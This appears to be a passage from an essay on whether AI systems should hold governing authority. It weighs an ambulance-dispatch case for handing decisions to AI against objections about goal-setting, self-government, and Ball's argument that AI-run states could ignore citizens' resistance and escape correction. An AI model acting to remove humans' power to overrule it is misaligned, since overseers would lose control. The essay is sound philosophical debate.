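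The case for giving AI authority rests on results, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, which rests on what people would want. Supporters compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer. A stronger version starts with a service that many people depend on. Suppose that mistakes by human ambulance dispatchers cause 500 deaths a year in some country, and that long trials show an AI's mistakes would cause only 200. Keeping people in charge then means 300 more deaths a year, and the patients who die have not agreed to die for the principle of human control. A voter who insists on human dispatchers is choosing for them as well as for herself. Because this argument is based on harm to others, its supporters don't have to call anyone's refusal irrational. It also has some support from Joseph Raz's view that an authority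 is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A parliament could hand over the service openly after the trials and keep the power to take it back.

The argument is hard to resist in that form, but governing involves much more than it covers. The trial could measure success by counting deaths because everyone agreed that fewer deaths were better. If the AI saved those 300 people by sending ambulances to cities first, somebody would have to decide how long people in remote villages should wait, and no trial could settle that. König and Wenzelburger (2026) draw this distinction in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*. They accept that algorithms may help choose the means to goals that people have already set, but think it is dangerous to let algorithms into the part of politics where people set the goals. In their view, democratic politics involves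 a kind of learning that algorithms cannot replace by optimising.

Defenders of self-government can also accept that people will sometimes choose worse. David Enoch's point about the sovereignty of the father who wanted his salt applies to citizens too, since they may value both having a say and getting a good result. Amodei has himself said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. This reply is strongest when the people who choose badly also suffer the consequences, and weakest in the ambulance case, where others do.

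Ball (2026) gives a further reason in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay on OpenAI's website. He argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can do the policing and the paperwork, and data centres produce the revenue, a government may no longer need that cooperation. People could then lose their influence even if they kept their votes. Tanzania's farmers could at least neglect the communal plots, and Leicester's parents could fill the courts and the police cells, but a government that ran on AI could ignore both kinds of resistance. On this argument, an AI's good record in dispatching ambulances should not reassure people, because it dates from a time when they could still overrule the AI.

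Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks avoids the worst of these problems, and the other executives would probably accept something like it. But many government jobs involve both. An AI may well predict better than a judge whether a defendant will flee, but how much risk of flight justifies jailing someone is a political choice, and a system that does the whole job has to include an answer to it.
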